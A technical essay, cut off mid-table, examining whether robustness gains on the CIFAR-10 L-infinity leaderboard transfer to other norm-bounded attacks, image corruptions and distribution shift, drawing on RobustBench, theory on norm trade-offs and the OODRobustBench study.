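# Do gains on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity robustness leaderboard carry over to other attacks, image corruptions and distribution shift?

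## What the leaderboard measures, and what it would mean for a gain to carry over

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train image classifiers on 50,000 of them and keep 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers and returns one class. CIFAR-10 is nearly solved as a plain recognition task. The undefended reference network in *VanillaBench* (2026) classifies 99.44% of the test images correctly.

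An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. The L-infinity score is the percentage of test images a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, includes one normally trained network for comparison. It labels 94.78% of the test images correctly without an attack, but its L-infinity score is 0.0%. The best defended networks score about 74%.

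Real attackers can change an image in other ways, and cameras add noise and blur with no attacker involved. We can't tell from L-infinity scores alone whether models with higher scores also cope better with these changes, partly because of how RobustBench works.

### Norms, attacks and adversarial training

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the attacker may change any of them. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value, but each by at most 8/255. An L2 budget of 0.5 limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

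Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, that the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Researchers therefore run attacks and measure the share of images that the model still labels correctly. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a poor defence look good.

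The defence behind nearly all the high entries is adversarial training, which means training a model on images that an attack has altered to cause errors. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

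Here x is an image, y its correct class, f the network with weights θ, and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change to the image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents the trainer, who adjusts the weights to keep that worst-case loss low.

Training code only approximates the inner part, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a small random change and computes whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. It then moves each value a fixed step in that direction and brings any value more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 for each training image, so a training iteration needs about nine times as much computation as a normal one. The norm affects only the limit on δ and the form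 of the step, so training for L2 instead means changing those two and keeping the same network, images and training schedule.

RobustBench scores the result with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes. One raises the ordinary training loss. The other reduces the gap between the network's score for the correct class and its scores for the rest, with the gap scaled so that shrinking all the outputs does not affect it. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. AutoAttack needs no tuning for each model, so it is practical to run the same way on everyone's models.

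### How RobustBench ranks defences

CIFAR-10 has separate rankings for L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255, L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, and common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. The corruption ranking involves no attacker, so a model's score is its accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over corruption types and severity levels.

The L-infinity and L2 rankings each test models under the threat model they were trained for. Croce and colleagues chose this deliberately, and they criticise an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing defences under threat models different from those used in training. Testing models on the threat they were trained for is a fair way to compare training methods, since a defence built for L-infinity is not claimed to resist L2 attacks. However, the L-infinity table does not show how its models perform under L2 attack, and the L2 table lists different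 networks.

The corruption ranking is less strict and includes some networks trained against L-infinity or L2 attacks. But in August 2025, RobustBench's corruption table included none of the L-infinity leaders from 2023 onwards.

To enter the leaderboard, a model must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these conditions tend to make standard attacks fail without being much harder to fool. Even with these conditions, AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robustness, so RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. The software prints a warning when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. One early defence that triggered this warning had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack,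 but restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it to 7.40%.

This also matters at the top of the table. Adding the MeanSparse operator to the leading network after training raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the operator then cut accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%, and RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second.

The leaderboard tests models at a single perturbation budget, and the order of two models can change at a different budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured robust accuracy as the budget grows. They found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under L2 when the budget differed from RobustBench's value. A model's rank can therefore change even if the kind of attack stays the same.

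The budget is also supposed to be small enough to leave a picture's true class unchanged, but 8/255 is sometimes too large. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and the language model GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. They classed 727 as invalid because the attack had blurred the original object beyond recognition or produced what looked like a different one. Assuming people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right, average human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This estimate is rough because all three people were members of the research team, but it suggests that the realistic ceiling for the L-infinity score is nearer 90% than 100%. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

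### The L-infinity leaders, 2018 to 2026

The PGD form of adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues published in 2018, scores 44.04% on RobustBench. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues added photographs from outside CIFAR-10 to the training set and reached 59.53%. By October 2020 the best score was 65.87%, which Gowal and colleagues reached by combining extra photographs with a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16. (A WideResNet is a standard convolutional design; the first number is its depth in layers and the second multiplies its width.) When they trained the same network without the extra photographs, it reached only 57.14%.

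In 2021 Rebuffi and colleagues raised the record slightly, to 66.56%, with better data augmentation, extra photographs and a network of the same size. Since then, most progress has come with training images produced by a generative model. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with 50 million generated images and no outside photographs. Later that year Peng and colleagues modified the WideResNet design and reached 71.07% with the same number of generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 73.71% by training a deeper network on 300 million distinct generated images, with sizes chosen using fitted scaling laws.

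The highest figure since then comes from a vision transformer, a different kind of network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports that its largest model scored 74.97% under AutoAttack (74.94% in the detailed table). That model has 302 million parameters, against 267 million for a WideResNet-70-16. It was not on RobustBench in April 2026, when the 2024 network still led. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks the 2024 network first.

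| Year | L-infinity score | Network | Extra or generated images | Larger network than the previous row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 66.6% (Rebuffi and colleagues) | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra photographs | No; same size as the 2020 leader |
| 2023 | 70.7% (Wang and colleagues); 71.1% later that year (Peng and colleagues) | WideResNet-70-16; modified version of it | 50 million generated | No |
| 2024 | 73.7% (Bartoldson and colleagues) | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | Yes |
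| 2025 | 75.0% (Wu and colleagues), not on RobustBench | Vision transformer, ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | No, but larger than in 2023 |
| 2026 | 73.7%, still first on RobustBench in April | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | Same model as in 2024 |

RobustBench's "extra data" column marks the 2023 and 2024 leaders as using none, because it counts only outside photographs. The leaderboard reports the use of generated images separately, in a note under each paper's title.

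The gains in the table are also hard to attribute to any one ingredient, because several changed at once. Some entries do isolate network size. Three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2021, each with 100 million generated images, score 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%, from smallest to largest. But a bigger network isn't always the best use of compute. With the same training compute as the 2023 leader, Bartoldson and colleagues got 71.59% from a network with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as the leader's. Longer training also helped Wu and colleagues' large transformer, which scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and gained the rest of its score by continuing to 10,000.

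Small gaps near the top of the leaderboard are weak evidence that one model is more robust than another. On 10,000 test images, a score around 74% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Evaluation protocols also differ. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks, uses a quarter of the test images, and reports figures about half a point above RobustBench's for the same models. The rise from 66.6% to about 74% is much larger than either the standard error or this difference.

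### The same model or the same recipe

"The gains carry over to L2 attacks" can mean two things, and papers often support one while readers take away the other.

A gain carrying over can mean that the trained model itself is better. For example, if two networks trained against L-infinity attacks score 60% and 70% against those attacks, and the second also does better against L2 attacks, which neither was trained on, we can call this model transfer. Anyone who has to deploy a single network without knowing which attacks it will face needs this kind of transfer.

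It can also mean that the recipe (the generated images, network design and training schedule) is better. In recipe transfer, the same recipe is used to train one network against L-infinity attacks and another, from scratch, against L2 attacks, and each beats its rivals in its own ranking. This is useful to know when choosing how to train, but the two networks have different weights, and neither has been tested against the other's attack.

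The evidence for recipe transfer is strong. Wang and colleagues set records in both rankings with one recipe, reaching 70.69% for L-infinity and 84.86% for L2. Wu and colleagues list several recipes under both norms, including their own and those of Rebuffi and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues (2022). The rows below are those with the same network, number of generated images and training length under both norms.

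| Recipe | Network | Generated images | L-infinity score of the L-infinity-trained network | L2 score of the L2-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 61.51% | 78.10% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 64.20% | 80.42% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 84.86% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2,000 epochs | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 85.40% |
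| Wu and colleagues, 2,000 epochs | ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 72.17% | 85.67% |
| Wu and colleagues, 6,000 epochs | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 72.52% | 85.86% |

The recipes rank in the same order in both columns. From the first row to the last, the L-infinity score rises by 11.0 points and the L2 score by 7.8. Whatever improves these recipes for one norm also improves them for the other, at least when a network is retrained for that other norm. But no row tests an L-infinity-trained network under L2 attack, so the table doesn't measure model transfer.

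Even the weaker claim is open for the recipe at the top of RobustBench. Bartoldson and colleagues trained only for L-infinity on CIFAR-10, as Wu and colleagues point out, and published no L2 counterpart.

Networks trained with the same recipe can differ by several percentage points in accuracy on corrupted images. RobustBench's corruption table includes two WideResNet-70-16 networks from Rebuffi and colleagues' recipe, one L-infinity-trained and one L2-trained. The L-infinity network classifies 82.82% of corrupted images correctly, and the L2 network 88.23%. A claim that the recipe helps with corruptions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the network.

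### Measuring how much carries over

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study to compare models' L-infinity scores with their results on other tests, covering 706 models. It divides the other tests into two kinds. Under threat shift, a model is tested on ordinary images against an attack it was not trained against. Under dataset shift, the images differ from the training distribution because they are corrupted or come from another source. In the study's first version, from October 2023, the highest L-infinity score in the table of leading models is just under 71%, achieved by Wang and colleagues' network. That version predates the 2024 and 2025 leaders.

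One can plot each model as a point, with its L-infinity score on the horizontal axis and its other result on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line b through the points. Four measures describe the plot.

R-squared measures how closely the points follow the line. It equals one minus a ratio: the sum of the points' squared vertical distances from the line, divided by the sum of their squared vertical distances from their average height. An R-squared of 1 means every point lies on the line, and a value near 0 means the line predicts the points' heights little better than their average does.

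Rank correlation compares the order in which two tests place the models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. It is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The conversion rate is the slope of the line, or the number of points gained on the other test for each point gained in L-infinity score. Li and colleagues use the term this way.

Effective robustness concerns a single model f. It is the distance between the model's result on the other test and the result that the line predicts from its L-infinity score:

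$$R'(f) = R_{\text{other}}(f) - b\big(R_{L\infty}(f)\big)$$

Taori and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 for ordinary accuracy, and Li and colleagues adapted it to accuracy under attack. A positive value means the model does better than models with the same L-infinity score usually do.

An invented example shows how far these measures can come apart. Five models have the following results.

| Model | L-infinity score | Result on another attack |
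|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30.1% |
| B | 55% | 30.8% |
| C | 60% | 32.2% |
| D | 65% | 32.8% |
| E | 70% | 34.1% |

The five models are in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is exactly 1. The best-fitting line is b(x) = 20 + 0.2x, with an R-squared of 0.99. The L-infinity score is therefore an excellent guide to which of these five models does best against the other attack, but each extra point on the leaderboard corresponds to only about 0.2 points against that attack. Model E beats model A by 20 points on the leaderboard and by 4 on the other attack. If the line held up to a perfect L-infinity score, a model with that score would still fail on 60% of the images under the other attack.

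A sixth model, F, has an L-infinity score of 50% and scores 33% on the other attack. The line through the first five models predicts 30% for it, so its effective robustness is +3 points, compared with +0.1 for model E. But E is safer against the other attack, at 34.1%, because its higher L-infinity score more than makes up for its lower effective robustness. A model can also improve on both tests while its effective robustness falls. If a change to model C raises its L-infinity score from 60% to 70% and its score on the other attack from 32.2% to 33%, its effective robustness drops from +0.2 to −1, because the line predicts 34% at the new L-infinity score.

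## Theory: what resistance to L-infinity attacks implies about other changes to an image

An L-infinity score alone guarantees almost nothing against L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. Some protection is likely, though, because both attackers can make many of the same changes to an image. The amount of protection depends on which colour values a network relies on and how evenly it uses them.

### The two budgets in numbers

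The changes an L-infinity attacker can make form a cube centred on the original image, with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. Each value can change by at most 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a corner of the cube, every value has changed by the full amount, so the L2 length is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. At the centre of a face, only one value has changed, so the L2 length is 0.031. This is also the radius of the largest L2 ball that fits inside the cube, and it is a sixteenth of the L2 budget.

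An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can stay well inside the cube or go far outside it.

| Values the attacker changes, all equally | Change to each value | Position relative to the cube |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 2.3/255 | Well inside |
| 254 | 8/255 | At the edge |
| 100 | 12.8/255 | Outside |
| 10 | 40/255 | Far outside |
| 1 | 127.5/255 | Far outside |

A network that resists every change in the cube also resists the changes in the first two rows, but not necessarily those in the other three. A random change of length 0.5 barely leaves the cube: on average, only one or two of its 3,072 values exceed 8/255. But attackers don't choose changes at random, so the protection depends on how concentrated the most damaging change is in a few values.

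A linear classifier shows this exactly. It multiplies each colour value by a weight, adds up the results and picks one of two classes according to whether the total is above or below a threshold. If an image's total is a distance m from the threshold, the smallest changes that flip the label have these sizes:

$$d_\infty = \frac{m}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad d_1 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_\infty}$$

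Here w is the list of weights, and its L1 norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of their absolute values. The L2 distance is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the L-infinity distance. This ratio is 1 if the classifier uses a single colour value and about 55 if it uses all 3,072 equally. If k weights are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is √k. A classifier that just withstands an L-infinity change of 8/255 therefore also withstands an L2 change of 0.5 if it spreads its weight evenly over at least 254 values, about 8% of the image.

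If the spread of the weights stays the same, a gain in L-infinity distance brings a proportional gain in L2 distance. But training against L-infinity attacks can change the spread. The attacker can reduce m by 8/255 times the sum of the absolute weights, so training lowers that sum. In linear models, this tends to shrink many weights to zero. The classifier then relies on fewer values, and the L2 distance grows proportionally less than the L-infinity distance.

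Curved decision boundaries further weaken the link between L-infinity and L2 robustness, because the ratio between the two distances can differ from one image to the next. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) gives a two-dimensional example in which every data point is at L2 distance 1 from a parabolic boundary, but the L-infinity distances vary.

### When resistance to one norm costs resistance to another

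*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that resistance to L-infinity attacks and resistance to L1 attacks can be mutually exclusive. The proof uses an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals y with high probability, and d weak features. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for some constant α. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the class, but the sum of all d predicts it well.

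An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η can shift every weak feature enough that together they look like the opposite class, and an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can do the same to the strong feature.

The L-infinity attack makes the weak features of a class +1 example point to −1 but leaves its strong feature pointing to +1. The L1 attack makes the strong feature of a class −1 example point to +1 but leaves its weak features pointing to −1. The two attacked examples have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the classes swapped. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and their average is 50%, the same as guessing.

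The theorem does not cover L2. With 3,072 weak features and α = 2, a classifier using only them is right about 98% of the time, and the typical distances to the decision boundary are as follows:

| Classifier | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the weak features | 0.036 | 2 | 111 |
| Uses only the strong feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the weak features to the strong one multiplies the L-infinity distance by 28 and halves the L2 distance. If α were below 1, the same switch would increase the L2 distance. So even in this artificial task, a gain against L-infinity attacks can come with either a gain or a loss against L2 attacks.

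Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved a trade-off between robustness to L-infinity attacks and robustness to L2 attacks. Their two classes lie on two spheres, one inside the other. The best boundary against L2 attacks is a third sphere halfway between them. The best boundary against L-infinity attacks has a different shape and comes much closer to the inner sphere at some points. For radii of 1 and 2 in 3,072 dimensions, their formula gives an L2 distance of about 0.03 between this boundary and the inner sphere's pole, compared with 0.5 for the halfway sphere.

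This proof compares two ideal boundaries at their most exposed point. A leaderboard score is the share of images a model classifies correctly under attack, so a model can score well despite a few exposed points. Leaderboard models are also far from ideal under either norm, so they may be able to improve on both at once.

Tramèr and Boneh's experiments show that the trade-off between resisting different attacks is weaker on real images than on their artificial data. On CIFAR-10 they used an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. A network trained only against L-infinity attacks scored 71.0% under L-infinity attack and 16.4% under L1 attack. A network trained on whichever attack was stronger for each image scored 65.7% and 62.5%. These two scores add up to 128%, which the theorem rules out for the artificial data, so CIFAR-10 must contain features that resist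 both attacks. The combined network was still 5.3 points worse under L-infinity attack than the network trained only against L-infinity attacks, and 3.7 points worse under L1 attack than a network trained only against L1 attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that resistance to L-infinity attacks conflicts almost totally with resistance to small rotations and shifts. Moving the image can hide the strong feature among the weak ones, so a classifier that depends on the strong feature fails. On CIFAR-10, their L-infinity-trained network got only 8.7% of images right when the attacker could choose between an L-infinity change and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels. Training against both raised this to 65.7%, so here too the conflict is much milder on real images than in the theorem.

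### Resisting L1 and L-infinity attacks together

Resistance to L-infinity attacks guarantees little resistance to L2 attacks, but resistance to both L-infinity and L1 attacks guarantees more. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) calculated how much a model that resists both must also resist attacks in the norms between them, including L2.

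Suppose a model classifies an image correctly after any change within either an L1 budget of 12, a common choice for CIFAR-10, or the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. The smallest change in L2 terms that exceeds both budgets alters one colour value by just over 8/255 and spreads the rest of the L1 budget evenly over the other 3,071 values. Its L2 length is about 0.22, so the model is safe against L2 changes up to that size, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. This guarantee is seven times as large as the one from L-infinity resistance alone, but less than half of the leaderboard's L2 budget.

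For a linear classifier the guarantee is much stronger. Its boundary is flat, so if two changes leave the label alone, every change on the straight line between them does too. The safe region then includes the convex hull of the two shapes, which is everything that straight lines between their points can reach. The weights give nearly the same result in one line, because the square of ‖w‖₂ is never more than ‖w‖₁ times ‖w‖∞:

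$$d_2 \;\ge\; \sqrt{d_1 \, d_\infty} \;=\; \sqrt{12 \times 8/255} \;\approx\; 0.61$$

This exceeds 0.5, so a linear classifier that resists both extremes needs no separate L2 training.

Deep networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are linear only within small regions of image space. The stronger guarantee holds exactly only if such a region is large enough, and Croce and Hein designed a training method to enlarge the regions. With it, they could certify 35.4% accuracy for a small network on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L-infinity. With the other training methods they compared, they could certify 2% or less. These budgets are far below the leaderboard's, so the result is no guarantee for the leading networks.

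The linear formula has better support as a rule of thumb. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) retrained one L-infinity-trained network for three epochs with each of several pairs of L1 and L-infinity budgets. They chose the pairs so that the linear formula always gave about the same L2 radius, while the guarantee that holds for any boundary ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The retrained networks had similar L2 robustness, as the linear formula predicts, but some of the similarity may be due to the shared starting network and short retraining.

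The leading L-infinity networks don't meet the formula's L1 condition. In the same 2021 paper, the top L-infinity network from 2020 scored 65.6% under L-infinity attack but only 8.1% under L1 attack with a budget of 12. It scored 66.9% under L2 attack with a budget of 0.5. So the network resists L2 attacks much more than either guarantee can explain, presumably because it spreads its reliance over many colour values.

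### From errors in noise to nearby adversarial examples

It isn't obvious that adversarial training should help with common corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) found a direct connection between adversarial robustness and robustness to one corruption, Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each colour value.

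Consider a linear classifier again, with its flat boundary at L2 distance d from an image. Noise with standard deviation σ moves the image in all 3,072 dimensions, but only the movement towards the boundary can change the label. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The error rate μ in noise therefore fixes the distance to the nearest error:

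$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy image is 5.5 away from the original. If the classifier gets 1% of such images wrong, the formula puts the nearest error at a distance of only 0.23. Moving the boundary out to 0.5 would cut the error rate in the same noise to about three in ten million.

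Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on three kinds of CIFAR-10 network: normally trained, trained on noisy images and adversarially trained. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that produces a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. Adversarial training increased both the tolerable noise and the distance to the nearest error. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction. The errors found were further away than its noise tolerance implied, although PGD may have missed closer ones.

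Part of the argument also holds for nonlinear classifiers. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a flat boundary keeps noisy images as far from errors as any boundary with the same error rate can. The median L2 distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) for any classifier, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the error rate in noise. Raising the distance above the current bound requires reducing that error rate. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had already proved a similar link between test error and distance for data on a sphere. However, the inequality applies to attacks on noisy images, while RobustBench attacks clean ones. A low error rate in noise also doesn't ensure that the nearest error is far away. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes problems where adversarial examples exist even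 though the classifier makes no ordinary test errors.

The distances here are also L2 distances. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that most points in a high-dimensional cube have nearby L2 adversarial examples if the data are not too concentrated, but the same bound is uninformative for L-infinity. Inferring fewer errors in noise from a higher L-infinity score again requires assuming that the L2 distance has also grown.

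The argument doesn't extend to fog or low contrast. If an image's colour values have a standard deviation of 0.2, halving its contrast moves it an L2 distance of 5.5, as far as noise with σ = 0.1 does. But the noise is spread over thousands of random directions, and typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards any given boundary. The contrast change is all in one direction. If that direction leads towards a boundary, increasing the boundary's distance from the image from 0.2 to 0.5 makes no difference. Fog is similar, since it lays a smooth, bright pattern over the whole image.

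The accuracies that Ford and colleagues measured on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five levels of severity, fit this account.

| Corruption | Normal training | Adversarial training | Training with noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
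| Average over all corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

The argument predicts the gains on noise. It makes no prediction for blur, where adversarial training also helped. Later work explains such differences between corruptions by the spatial frequencies each one affects. Lower accuracy on clean images explains only part of the losses on fog and contrast. The adversarially trained network was 8 points behind the normal one in the lightest fog and 32 points behind in the heaviest.

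The argument can also fail for noise itself. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly pure black or white. Tramèr and Boneh found that an adversarially trained MNIST network learned to cut off pixel values at thresholds of about 0.3 and 0.7, so that changing a black or white pixel by up to 0.3 had little effect. This gives excellent L-infinity resistance, but the boundary is far from flat. Ford and colleagues measured 78.2% accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 for the adversarially trained network and 96.9% for a normal one. CIFAR-10 photographs contain many intermediate colour values, so thresholds would be much less useful there.

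### Resisting changes that matter

A model can also be too stable, giving the same answer after a change that alters the image's true class. Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to such changes in 2019. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the resulting images invariance adversarial examples and the usual kind sensitivity adversarial examples.

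They argue that training against norm-bounded attacks can't remove both kinds. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a picture of another class. If the training budget is below ε*, some larger but harmless changes may still fool the model. If the budget is above ε*, a model that gives the same answer for every change within the budget must mislabel the picture whose class changed.

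Avoiding the dilemma would require a distance measure that always places an image closer to images of its own class than to images of other classes. Norms don't do this. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that leaves the bird plainly visible. Finding a suitable measure is as hard as classification itself, because anyone who had one could classify every image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

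The evidence comes from MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 digits by at most 0.4 per pixel. People saw a different digit in 37% of the images altered automatically and 88% of those altered by hand. The researchers also tested a network mathematically guaranteed to have 87% accuracy against the original labels under changes up to this size. It agreed with people on 60% of the images altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. More robust models disagreed with people more often.

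A budget of 0.4 is about thirteen times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so this problem should be much smaller on CIFAR-10. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues thought the trade-off was not yet visible on harder image tasks because no model resisted attacks well enough. The trade-off may now be close to visible for some images, since human labelling by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change the true class. On those images, a model gets a higher L-infinity score by keeping the original label even though the class has changed.

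Excess stability may also explain the losses on fog and contrast. An L-infinity attacker can darken one area by 8/255 and brighten its neighbour by 8/255, which erases any difference between them of up to 16/255. A network that withstands this can't depend on such faint differences. Heavy fog and low contrast make many of the differences in a picture that faint, so the network has little left to use. Random noise also hides faint differences, which would fit the even larger loss on contrast in the network trained with noise. Ford and colleagues did not test this explanation.

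## Published models tested against attacks they were not trained on

Geometry alone doesn't determine whether an L-infinity gain helps or hurts against other attacks, so this has to be tested on real networks. In tests, networks with higher L-infinity scores usually resist L2 attacks and colour shifts better, but they have little or no advantage against L1 attacks or small distortions of shape.

### The 706 models in OODRobustBench

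Most of the evidence comes from OODRobustBench, in which Li and colleagues tested 706 models. Of these, 396 are CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255, and 239 are CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. Another 56 were trained against L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset. The remaining 15 are CIFAR-10 networks built to resist corruptions or attacks not defined by a norm.

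Only 187 of the 706 networks came from RobustBench or other publications. Li and colleagues trained the other 519 themselves, mostly by combining 20 standary network designs with four versions of adversarial training, and these tend to score lower than the published ones. They dropped any network whose ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy added up to less than 110 points, which left 557.

These tests used MM5, a version of the minimum-margin attack, because AutoAttack was too slow to run so many times. MM5 looks for the allowed change that most reduces the correct class's lead over the other classes, and runs about 32 times faster than AutoAttack. On the publicly available RobustBench models, the two attacks' results differ by 0.16 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Plain PGD would have been a much worse substitute. One network's accuracy was 62.6% under 100 steps of PGD,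 56.8% under MM5 and 56.3% under AutoAttack.

OODRobustBench includes 23 dataset shifts (15 corruptions, plus four sets of naturally shifted images for each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). It measures threat shift with six unseen attacks. RobustBench's own analysis was much narrower, covering three shifts and 39 models, according to the OODRobustBench project page.

### How the six unseen attacks work

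This benchmark tests L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks against six attacks. One is an L-infinity attack with the budget raised from 8/255 to 12/255, and another is an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5. The other four do not limit the norm of the change in colour values.

StAdv moves pixels instead of recolouring them. The attacker gives every pixel its own small displacement and reads the new colour from the displaced position, blending neighbouring pixels where necessary. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, write the attacker's problem as

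$$\min_f \; \ell_{\text{adv}}(x,f) + \tau\,\ell_{\text{flow}}(f)$$

Here f is the set of displacements. The first term falls as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. The second term, weighted by τ, penalises differences in how neighbouring pixels move. The resulting image looks like the original seen through slightly uneven glass.

A tiny movement can change colour values a lot. Suppose a dark area with value 50 meets a bright area with value 200. Moving the boundary by half a pixel changes the values beside it by 75, more than nine times the L-infinity budget of 8, while flat areas hardly change. L-infinity training never includes such large changes along edges, so there is little reason to expect it to help against such movements.

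ReColor solves the same kind of problem, but f assigns a replacement to each colour, so all pixels of one colour change in the same way. A penalty keeps the changes smooth. The attacker could make all the yellows slightly greener, for example, but could not change only one of two identical yellow pixels. These limited shifts in colour values are much like the changes in L-infinity training, but the attacker has less freedom.

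PPGD and LPA both limit the change by a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which measures how far apart a trained network's internal responses to the original and altered images are. The network here is AlexNet. LPIPS matches people's judgements of similarity better than a norm does. PPGD is PGD with an LPIPS limit instead of a norm limit, while LPA adds a term to the attacker's objective that penalises exceeding the limit. Neither attack caps the change to any single colour value, so both can go far outside the L-infinity cube.

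### Which results the L-infinity score predicts

Li and colleagues fitted a separate line for each unseen attack.

| Unseen attack | Budget | How closely L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models follow the line |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 12/255 | Closely; R-squared above 0.7 |
| L2 | 0.5 | Closely, but less than for the larger L-infinity budget; R-squared above 0.7 |
| ReColor | 0.06 | Closely |
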